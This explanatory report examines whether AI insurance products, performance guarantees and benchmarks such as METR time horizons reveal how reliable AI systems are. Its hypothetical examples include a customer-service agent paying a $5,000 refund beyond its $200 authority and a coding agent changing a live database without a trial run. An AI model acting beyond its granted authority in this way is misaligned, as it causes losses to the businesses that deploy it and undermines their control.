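| Average detection rate | Standard deviation | Guaranteed rate | Chance of a payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.8 points | 96% | 50% | $63,800 |
| 96% | 0.8 points | 95% | 11% | $8,100 |
| 96% | 0.8 points | 94% | 0.6% | $320 |
| 97% | 1.6 points | 95% | 11% | $16,200 |

The model in the last row is the most accurate on average, but it costs twice as much to insure at 95% as the steadier model. Prosiegel describes aiSure as insuring errors above the expected level, much as a reinsurer might cover an insurer's unexpectedly high losses. Customers bear the expected errors. A forecaster who saw only the premiums could therefore rank the accuracy of these two models incorrectly.

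The insurer here is mostly covering changes in the model's performance rather than chance variation in its errors. If errors were independent, chance would move the detection rate by only about 0.2 points from year to year. Larger swings come from causes that affect many predictions at once, such as a new camera in the factory or fraudsters who change their methods after the vendor trained its model.

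The insurer can easily misjudge those swings. With only five yearly results, a model whose true standard deviation is 1.2 points would look at least as steady as the one in the example about 22% of the time. The expected payment on that model would be about $27,200, more than three times what the insurer had allowed for.

### What the threshold reveals

Outsiders can learn more about an AI system's average performance from the guaranteed level than from the premium, if they know what triggers a payment. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*, Berger describes one design that pays for every error and another that pays when an error rate crosses a threshold.

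The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 100% guarantee for finding faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for preventing card fraud. Under the 100% guarantee, even the first missed fault counts, but the insurer may still expect some. Without knowing the price, we therefore can't tell from the guarantee how many faults the model misses.

The size of the payment can indicate how many errors the companies behind a guarantee expect. The German company TWAICE estimates the health of electric-car batteries and compensates customers if an estimate is off by more than 2%. Berger told Carrier Management (2022) that customers would get eight times what they had paid. The magazine took this to mean eight times the price of the battery, but eight times the fee for the estimate seems more plausible for such a small error. If each fee buys one estimate, compensation would use up all of TWAICE's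 revenue if one in eight estimates missed the 2% limit. The guarantee then implies that TWAICE and Munich Re expected a much lower error rate.

All of this depends on the factory finding the model's errors. In the bad year described above, the factory might discover only half of the 650 defects the model missed. The records would then show that the model found 9,350 of 9,675 defects, or 96.6%. The model would appear to have exceeded its guarantee, so the insurer would pay nothing.

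The customers named on Munich Re's *aiSure™* page include FUGU, which detects fraud in online shopping, MKIII, which predicts whether credit-union borrowers will repay, and SeismicAI, which warns of earthquakes. Later events show whether these companies' predictions were right, which may explain why they buy aiSure. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent errors that each cost little, so these guarantees are weak evidence about rare disasters.

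*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the specialist insurer Mosaic has also sold the cover since February 2026, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic has separately told the Financial Times that the output of large language models is too unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. The two positions are compatible because Mosaic requires historical data comparing a model's predictions with outcomes, which a fraud detector produces every day and a general-purpose chatbot mostly doesn't.

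Munich Re tells vendors that a performance guarantee can shorten sales cycles, and asks, "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" A POC, or proof of concept, is a customer's own trial of the system. If customers skip these trials, the guarantee replaces evidence that might have been more detailed. Faster sales also give vendors more to gain from a guarantee, which makes it a weaker signal of reliability.

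Eight years of guarantees should have produced a useful record of how often Munich Re paid compared with how often it expected to, but Munich Re does not publish losses for aiSure, as Leung and colleagues note. Its descriptions of how it calculates premiums also don't include prices. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the concept has claims experience behind it, but gave no figures.

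### Guarantees for generative AI

A defect detector is either right or wrong about a part, but two different summaries of a document can both be good. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore sets extra conditions for covering false information and harmful content. The guarantee should apply to one specified task, with clear limits on what users can ask. The contract must define a hallucination in advance, and the tests must cover a representative sample of inputs.

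Most generative products run on another company's foundation model, which can change without warning. Munich Re says it can respond to such a change by pausing the guarantee or adjusting its threshold or fee. If the threshold fell from 95% to 90% a week after a model update, that would be a much earlier sign of a problem than claims or an annual renewal could give. But normally only the insurer and the vendor would see it.

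The power to pause cover also makes the guarantee weaker evidence of reliability. A vendor might advertise insured performance in January, switch to a new model in March, and have no cover for that model until Munich Re has tested it. A forecaster therefore needs to check that the guarantee is still in force.

### Armilla, AIUC and Testudo

According to Leung and colleagues, three start-ups sell broader policies as managing general agents, so other companies pay most or all of the claims.

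| Company | Start | Highest limit listed | Insurers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | April 2025 | $25 million, since January 2026 | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | $50 million | None |
| Testudo | January 2026 | None | Lloyd's insurers, not identified |

Armilla has products for both AI vendors and the companies that buy from them, according to GARP, an association of risk professionals. "Armilla Guaranteed" backs a vendor's performance guarantee with money from a group of reinsurers, and "Armilla Insured" covers the liability of companies that deploy AI. Armilla also tests models itself and keeps a database of AI lawsuits. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) describes the database as a complement to the company's testing and underwriting.

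AIUC links its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard it wrote for AI agents used in business. Agents must reach set scores in quarterly tests, and AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. For hallucinations, AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and requires agents to pass an outside evaluation. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark and does not mention hallucinations. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC. They disclose the conflict of interest and also list AIUC-1's disadvantages, including the burden on companies of keeping up with changing rules.

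Testudo sells liability cover to mid-sized companies. It contributed to a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). However, the increase is measured from a time when few businesses used generative AI.

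None of the affirmative products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published record of how its claims develop over time. By mid-2026, Armilla and AIUC had been selling these policies for less than two years. The catalogue of 14 products lists no prices and names only one customer, Uber. The broker Marsh and the Lloyd's insurer Apollo announced an autonomous-vehicle programme for Uber in March 2026. Without knowing the price, a forecaster cannot infer from a $50 million limit what failure rate the insurer expects.

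Robot cover from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, dating from November 2026, costs about 20% more than conventional industrial cover. If the whole difference reflected expected losses, Tokio Marine would expect robots to generate about 20% more in claims. But in Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey, actuaries charged about 50% more when a failure probability was ambiguous, even for machines that failed independently. The 20% surcharge is therefore compatible with robots being no more dangerous than ordinary machinery.

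### What a policyholder must prove

A liability claim for an AI agent needs more evidence than a claim for a missed performance threshold. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) divides the proof into three parts: what the company permitted the system to do, what the system did, and a loss the policy covers.

In a hypothetical case, a company authorises its AI customer-service agent to give refunds of up to $200, and the agent pays out $5,000. To recover the money through insurance, the company needs a record of the $200 limit, logs showing how the agent came to exceed it, and a policy that covers the loss. If any of the three is missing, the company may have to bear the loss itself, perhaps after assuming for years that it was insured.

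Certification could help with the first two links by making companies keep records, but it could also give the insurer a reason not to pay. Trout and colleagues point out that cyber policies sometimes lead to disputes when a customer has let its security certificate lapse or misrepresented it. The same could happen with AI. Companies that had stopped following the rules would probably have the most failures, so if the insurer refused their claims, paid claims would make certified agents look safer than they were.

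### The map of 55 threats

Leung and colleagues give the broadest view of what insurers say they cover. Three people independently judged each pairing of a threat with a product, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. Insurers had no public position on 969 of the 1,430 pairings. They claimed to cover 243, were unclear on 127 and excluded 91. The study also sorts AI risks into four tiers.

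- **Insured.** Several products name the threat. Examples are hallucination, copyright infringement, data leaks, bias and model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data move away from the training data.
- **Silent.** Older policies might pay, depending on their wording. One example is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved.
- **Excluded.** Some insurers refuse the threat, though others may insure it.
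- **Outside ordinary private insurance.** This tier has three cases: agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out; companies that lie about their AI; and a failure at a foundation model provider that affects many customers.

Hallucination is in the first tier, although insurers such as Berkley exclude it from ordinary policies. Its inclusion suggests that some insurers think they can price the risk, but it is not evidence that hallucination has become rare.

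The products also should not be ranked by how many threats they cover. AIUC's policy is counted as covering 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and aiSure 12. A general phrase such as "AI agent failure" counts as cover for every threat it could plausibly include, and many of the 55 overlap. The aiSure figure is low because a performance guarantee makes a narrower promise, but that promise may be better evidence of reliability because it commits the insurer to a measured result.

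As Leung and colleagues warn, these counts are upper bounds, because they come from insurers' public claims and not from signed contracts.

### The first loss history

Insurers could base prices on incidents and lawsuits from outside their own claims records. Sellers (2026) offers a start in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, but reports that companies deploying AI barely appear in the data so far.

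This history differs from the ways a customer-service agent or a loan model might fail. A convincing deepfake is harmful because the AI worked well, and copyright suits don't depend on wrong answers. An insurer could use these cases to price fraud or copyright cover, but they are little evidence of how often AI gets its tasks wrong.

The counts also don't show how many companies used the AI systems, and for how many tasks, without being sued. With those figures, and if all 249 lawsuits concerned the same kind of system, an insurer could estimate how often such suits occur to within about 10%, with 90% probability. A total that mixes copyright disputes with injuries and false answers supports a much weaker estimate.

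According to Leung and colleagues, a companion to the map of threats compares the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claim to cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be rare, but it is also unlikely to make the news. If a lender's model slowly gets worse at predicting defaults, the lender will see more bad loans, but journalists and courts may never hear about the model.

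Allianz says in *AI Risk* that the number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses remains limited, but that AI probably contributes to many others where nobody can prove it. A low claims count could therefore mean that AI is reliable or that insurers are recording its failures as ordinary business mistakes.

### Small stakes and conflicting interests

An insurer that covers an AI system may be risking very little. A reinsurer with a hypothetical $30 billion in capital would lose 0.05% of it by paying a full $15 million limit, so it could write the policy without a firm opinion of the system. It might even accept an expected loss in exchange for claims data that would help it price larger policies later. Trout and colleagues suggest that the main value of these early products may be what insurers learn from them.

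The start-ups have more at stake, but they have conflicts of interest. AIUC maintains the standard and sells the insurance linked to it, while Armilla evaluates models and arranges their cover. A managing general agent on a 20% commission, for example, would earn $100,000 in the first year from a policy with a $500,000 premium, whatever claims followed. If a strict test turned away half of the applicants, the agent would lose half of its commission. Losses from a lenient test would fall mainly on the insurers that back the policies.

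Those insurers can withdraw their backing after bad results, which would probably ruin the start-up. This gives the start-up a strong incentive to be careful once losses appear. But the market is less than two years old and claims can take years to settle, so the insurers may not yet know whether their agents have chosen well.

### The insurers' reply

Insurers would say their cover is informative because they choose customers carefully. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and 50 of them have reliable systems. After testing the systems, an insurer accepts 35 of the reliable ones and 5 of the unreliable ones, so 87.5% of the systems it insures are reliable. A forecaster who learns that a particular system passed would be right to become much more confident that it is reliable, but would be badly wrong to apply the 87.5% figure to all AI systems, since the true share is 50%.

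Inspection can also change the system. Trout and colleagues recommend two rounds of audits, with time in between for the customer to fix problems found in the first. The boiler insurer Hartford worked in a similar way, and the boilers it insured probably became safer than uninspected ones.

There is some evidence that insurers adjust prices based on what their inspections find. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for strong security. This evidence doesn't show whether the prices match later losses.

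Trout and colleagues' evidence on losses is less convincing. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best quarter and the worst was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. They attribute much of this gap to better selection and loss control. But sorting insurers by their results produces a gap even if all are equally skilled. If 20 identical insurers had loss ratios that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best five would have loss ratios about 49 points lower than the worst five in a typical year. It would be better to test whether the same insurers stay near the top from year to year.

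In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have made their customers safer, or they may have dropped the riskiest ones. The difference matters to a regulator who wants to reduce harm, but less to a forecaster, who could treat insurance as a good sign in either case.

The reply is strongest for large policies, because thorough inspection is expensive. Trout and colleagues admit that inspection currently takes too much work for many customers. If testing an agent costs $20,000, an insurer can justify it for a $500,000 premium but not for a $2,000 one. Hartford, now called HSB, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Unless it has found a cheap way to test their systems, its willingness to insure a small business is probably much weaker evidence of reliability than its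 willingness to insure a boiler once was.

Trout and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to report annual figures on AI policies, premiums and loss ratios, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Outsiders could then check the insurers' argument by comparing insurers that test AI systems with those that rely on questionnaires. They would also need the number of claims per task or per customer, because an insurer can lower its loss ratio by overcharging.

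## Insurance signals compared with benchmarks

Regulators don't yet collect the figures that Trout and colleagues want, so forecasters have to weigh the signals insurers already give against the tests AI researchers publish. The tests usually come first, often within weeks or months of a model's release, but most measure capability rather than reliability. An insurance signal could still be the earliest evidence of reliability if the insurer saw how a system fails in use and acted before anyone published the same information. Hartford's boiler inspectors provided such early evidence, and Waymo's claims data nearly did. Nobody has yet shown this for AI agents.

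### Time horizons at different success rates

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It was about 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year later, Cotra (2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

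Few customers would accept an agent that fails half the time, and no insurer would cover one cheaply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate a horizon for a higher success rate, such as 80%. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, then finds the length at which that chance is 80%. If a model had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, the same curve would put its 95% horizon at about 24 minutes and its 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes.

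The curve is least trustworthy at those high success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model would be unlikely to succeed on 99% of the shorter tasks in the example but only 95% of the longer ones. There are also too few tasks to measure such success rates directly. By the rule of three, completing all 228 would show only that a model fails on fewer than 1.3% of similar tasks.

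The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes this wide range to the small number of very long tasks and to the best models having nearly saturated the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also called its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast capability is growing than of how long a task anyone can safely give a particular model.

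METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did better where a computer could check the answer. Many of the claims that worry insurers, such as those over bad professional advice, come from work that is harder to check.

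AI performance in real use may differ widely from benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a task and of success. Still, an insurer with similar data from its customers might know something that benchmarks miss. In this case, the developers published the figures themselves, so the gap was visible without an insurer's data.

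### What repeated runs add

An agent that completes a task once may fail when given the same task again. Rabanser and colleagues ran 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench five times each, and found that consistency was low for all the models. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts on 97% of tasks, but would succeed all five times on only 3%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 97% figure to a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time, such as one who wants the same refund policy applied every day.

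Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks but hardly at all on GAIA. Most models performed well despite technical faults such as a failed connection, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The models' stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but on GAIA it hasn't become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help its owner decide which tasks to check.

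The customer-service tests also recorded broken rules, most often wrong amounts of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund. These mistakes are closer to insurable losses than a failed puzzle is. But earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, and accuracy rose for every agent once Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks. An insurer that based its premiums on the full set would have charged customers too much because of the benchmark's errors.

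Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do, and stronger models have come out since. But such tests measure reliability more directly than an insurance premium can, and anyone can read the results.

### Prices built on tests

Trout and colleagues want insurers to put the results of such tests into a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared-fault loading) / (1 − profit margin)

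The system and sector terms adjust for the agent's design and the business it works in. Severity comes from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system behave as badly as possible. Probability comes from performance evaluations, which Trout and colleagues describe as "quasi-actuarial data". A price calculated this way can't be independent of those evaluations. If the test tasks are easier than real ones, the scores will be too optimistic and the premium will be too low.

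Trout and colleagues consider general benchmarks too imprecise for pricing insurance on a particular deployment. The price may therefore reflect information that benchmarks don't provide, from private tests of the customer's own system and from the model provider's usage data. The usage data could show which version a customer runs, whether its content filters are on, and how often its agent moves money or changes outside systems.

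Such data could reveal a problem long before claims do. The customer-service agent in the earlier example has 2 claims a year. If staff also correct it 200 times a year, or about 17 times a month, and a model update doubles its error rate, the insurer would see about 33 corrections in the next month. At the old error rate, fewer than one month in 1,000 would have that many. Claims would rise to about 4 a year, but even at the old rate, 14% of years would have 4 or more. The forecaster benefits only if the insurer then responds visibly, such as by raising the price before renewal.

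### Pricing from an agent's recorded actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose trace-economic underwriting in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. The method prices each piece of work using its trace, the log of what the agent did, together with the customer's circumstances, because the same action can cost one customer nothing and another a large sum.

1. A program sorts the agent's actions into classes, such as reading, writing, moving money or deleting.
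2. It scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens and how clearly the log would tie the agent to any harm. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
3. It calculates a risk score *R* for the whole trace, giving 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the worst fifth. The probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
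4. It multiplies that probability by the insured part of the likely loss, after the deductible and up to the limit, with a discount if the agent's responsibility would be hard to prove.

In a worked example, a coding agent edits a program that reads dates and then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the edit scores 0.08 and the database change scores 0.62. The method gives a 22% chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. An extra charge for the worst outcomes brings the premium to $12,324.

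Under the method's own rule, the calculation should use the worst fifth of the ten actions, which is two, but the example uses only the worst one. With two, the chance of failure would be about 13% and the expected loss about $3,800. A small modelling choice can thus change the insurer's apparent estimate of an agent's risk by 40%.

Xu and colleagues had no real insurance claims and tested their method on a simulated portfolio. The average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one price for the whole product to $569 with trace-based prices. They drew each task's true failure probability from a range calibrated to published benchmark failure rates, generated the agent's actions from that probability with some noise, and then checked how well they could estimate the probability from the actions. The small error shows that the method works on simulated data that suits it, and that data was itself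 based partly on benchmarks.

Real traces were a harder test. Across 5,000 recorded runs by coding agents, a failed run scored as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate set of 1,000 real runs, reviewing the riskiest 19% cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. The actions in those runs were real, but the researchers used their own rules to set the dollar losses and the share of each loss that a review prevents.

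Experts reviewed 300 of the method's labels and accepted 295 unchanged. But they fully agreed that the reason given for the loss was sound in only 54% of cases, and partly agreed in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the results compare pricing policies and are not final rates. They also warn that the link between actions and failure can reverse, since a customer-service agent may fail by doing too little. An insurer could replace the assumed figures with its own customers' traces and claims, and its prices would then reflect evidence that no benchmark contains.

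### Incidents compared with usage

Trout and colleagues' index of incidents per unit of use avoids some of this circularity because it counts reported incidents rather than test scores. It divides an average of four incident series (public reports, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures) by an average of five usage series, including active users, messages and business spending on AI models, which counts twice. With 2023 set to 1, incidents had reached 3.77 by 2025 and usage 19.26, which gives the 80% fall mentioned earlier.

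Removing any one series leaves the ratio between 11% and 31%. Removing two still produces a clear fall in 35 of 36 combinations, and the exception is largely due to missing data for 2023. These checks show that the result doesn't depend on any single source, but they can't detect a bias that most of the sources share.

If the share of incidents that become public had fallen from 10% to 2% as AI failures stopped being news, under-reporting alone would explain the whole decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown. The company disclosures, by contrast, include banned accounts and blocked content, so they count harm that the companies prevented and rise when a company gets better at catching misuse. Usage figures are also distorted, because newer models can use many more tokens, the small units of text that providers count, to produce a slightly better answer.

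The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. A forecaster can treat the index as modest evidence that problems are growing more slowly than use.

### Can insurers price frontier AI at all?

The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of individual developers. Trout and colleagues cite their work for two of the difficulties: claims data goes out of date, and customers know things about their own systems that insurers don't.

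*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author was also lead author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, makes a more hopeful case, but only under narrow conditions. It proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It argues that such a market is unlikely to appear by itself. In support of the hopeful view, Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers' pricing was remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very limited data. That accuracy is hard to check for the disasters that matter most, because too few have happened.

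A mutual for AI developers would have the same problem. If it covered five developers for ten years without a catastrophe, the rule of three would show only that each developer's risk is below 6% a year. Annual risks of one in 100 and one in 1,000 would both easily fit that record, so the mutual would have to base its prices on inspections and judgement. Those prices might still rank the developers correctly, since inspectors can compare five companies' precautions without knowing the absolute risk.

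The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout and colleagues mostly confine their pricing proposals to businesses that build on or use the big developers' models, because there are enough of these businesses to spread the risk. They consider the worst catastrophes nearly uninsurable in private markets. The open question is whether frequent testing can replace claims experience for ordinary customers, and only comparing test-based prices with later losses could settle that.

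### Losses above the limit

Even an accurately priced premium reflects only the losses the insurer would have to pay. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing an accident. The first developer's accident would cause $50 million in damage and the second's would cause $50 billion. With a $50 million limit on each policy, the insurer's expected payout is $500,000 a year for each developer, so their premiums could be identical although the expected harm differs a thousandfold.

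A developer may have no reason to buy liability cover far above the value of its assets. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay $50 billion in damages whatever a court decides, so any cover far above $1 billion would mainly benefit the victims. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A low limit therefore doesn't show that the developer considers a larger accident unlikely.

Large companies often buy cover in layers, and the price of each layer gives a little information about larger losses. If insurers charge $400,000 a year for the $50 million of cover above the first $50 million, they can't expect to pay out that whole layer more than once in 125 years. Premiums give no information about losses above the top layer.

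### How far to update on a pledge

Suppose a forecaster thinks a seller's system has a 30% chance of being reliable before seeing the seller's pledge. If 60% of sellers with reliable systems and 20% of those with unreliable systems would make the pledge, then out of 100 sellers, 18 with reliable systems and 14 with unreliable ones would make it. Seeing the pledge therefore raises the chance that the system is reliable from 30% to 18/32, or about 56%.

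| Reliable sellers who pledge | Unreliable sellers who pledge | Chance of reliability after a pledge | Chance after no pledge | Share of all sellers who pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| 60% | 45% | 36% | 24% | 50% |

The second row better describes unreliable sellers when a pledge brings in a lot of business or has broad exclusions, as BYD's may. A forecaster can use the last column as a rough check on the assumptions. If four in five comparable sellers have made the pledge, neither row can be right, and the pledge probably separates reliable sellers from unreliable ones less well than the forecaster assumed.

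How much a pledge should change a forecast depends on the evidence the forecaster has already used. Suppose a published test result is twice as likely for a reliable system as for an unreliable one, and raises the chance that the system is reliable from 30% to 46%. If the seller made its pledge for reasons unrelated to the test, and reliable sellers are still three times as likely to make one, the chance rises further to 72%. But if every seller with that test result makes the pledge, the chance stays at 46%. The forecaster should therefore estimate how often reliable and unreliable sellers with the same public scores would make the pledge.

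### A ranking of the signals

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence in the earlier sections, since nobody has scored these signals against later failures.

| Rank | Signal | Informativeness | Independence | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims per mile or per task, with enough exposure | High | High | Almost three years before an independent study of Waymo, but much less before other crash statistics |
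| 2 | Price rise or loss of cover for one product that the insurer tests or monitors | High | Medium to high | Possibly months; unmeasured |
| 3 | Performance guarantee with a published threshold and a large payment, still in force | Medium to high | Medium | Could precede data from public use |
| 4 | Unlimited pledge that the seller pays for itself | Medium | Medium | Little so far |
| 5 | Price difference between two similar customers of one insurer | Medium | Medium if the insurer tests them | Up to a year late |
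| 6 | Premium for a new kind of AI policy | Low | Low | Usually none |
| 7 | Launch of a policy, or a high limit | Low | Low | Usually none |
| 8 | Blanket exclusion of AI | Very low | Low | None |
| 9 | Silent cover | None | None | None |

Repeated tests of the exact product on realistic tasks would deserve about as much weight as the second signal, and outsiders can inspect the method. An ordinary capability benchmark is available earlier than almost any signal in the table, but it belongs nearer the middle as evidence of reliability. Lemonade's discount for Tesla's software would rank well above the sixth row if Lemonade published the claims data behind it.

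Product pages and press releases mostly supply the sixth and seventh signals, while the better ones usually stay private.

### Data for a proper test

To find out whether insurance signals predict reliability, researchers would need records that link each signal to a particular system:

- the date, price, limit, deductible and exclusions of each offer, including refusals and sellers that made no pledge
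- the model version at the time and the date of every later update
- the number of tasks the system completed, by type
- failures that customers or auditors found, whether or not they led to a claim
- the cost of each claim, with enough time for late ones to arrive
- every benchmark score and safety report that was public when the insurer or seller decided

Researchers could then forecast each system's failure rate over the next six months twice, once from the public tests alone and once from the tests and the insurance signal together. If the second forecast is more accurate for systems not used to build the forecasts, the signal adds predictive information that the tests lack. Repeating the comparison with signals that are one, three and six months old would show how far in advance the signal improves the forecast.

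If an insurer charged less for the more reliable of two similar systems 60% of the time, the test would need about 190 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from random guessing at the usual 5% significance level. At 70%, it would need about 47 pairs. A large broker may already handle enough renewals to supply these pairs, but it would also have to persuade its customers to share their failure records.
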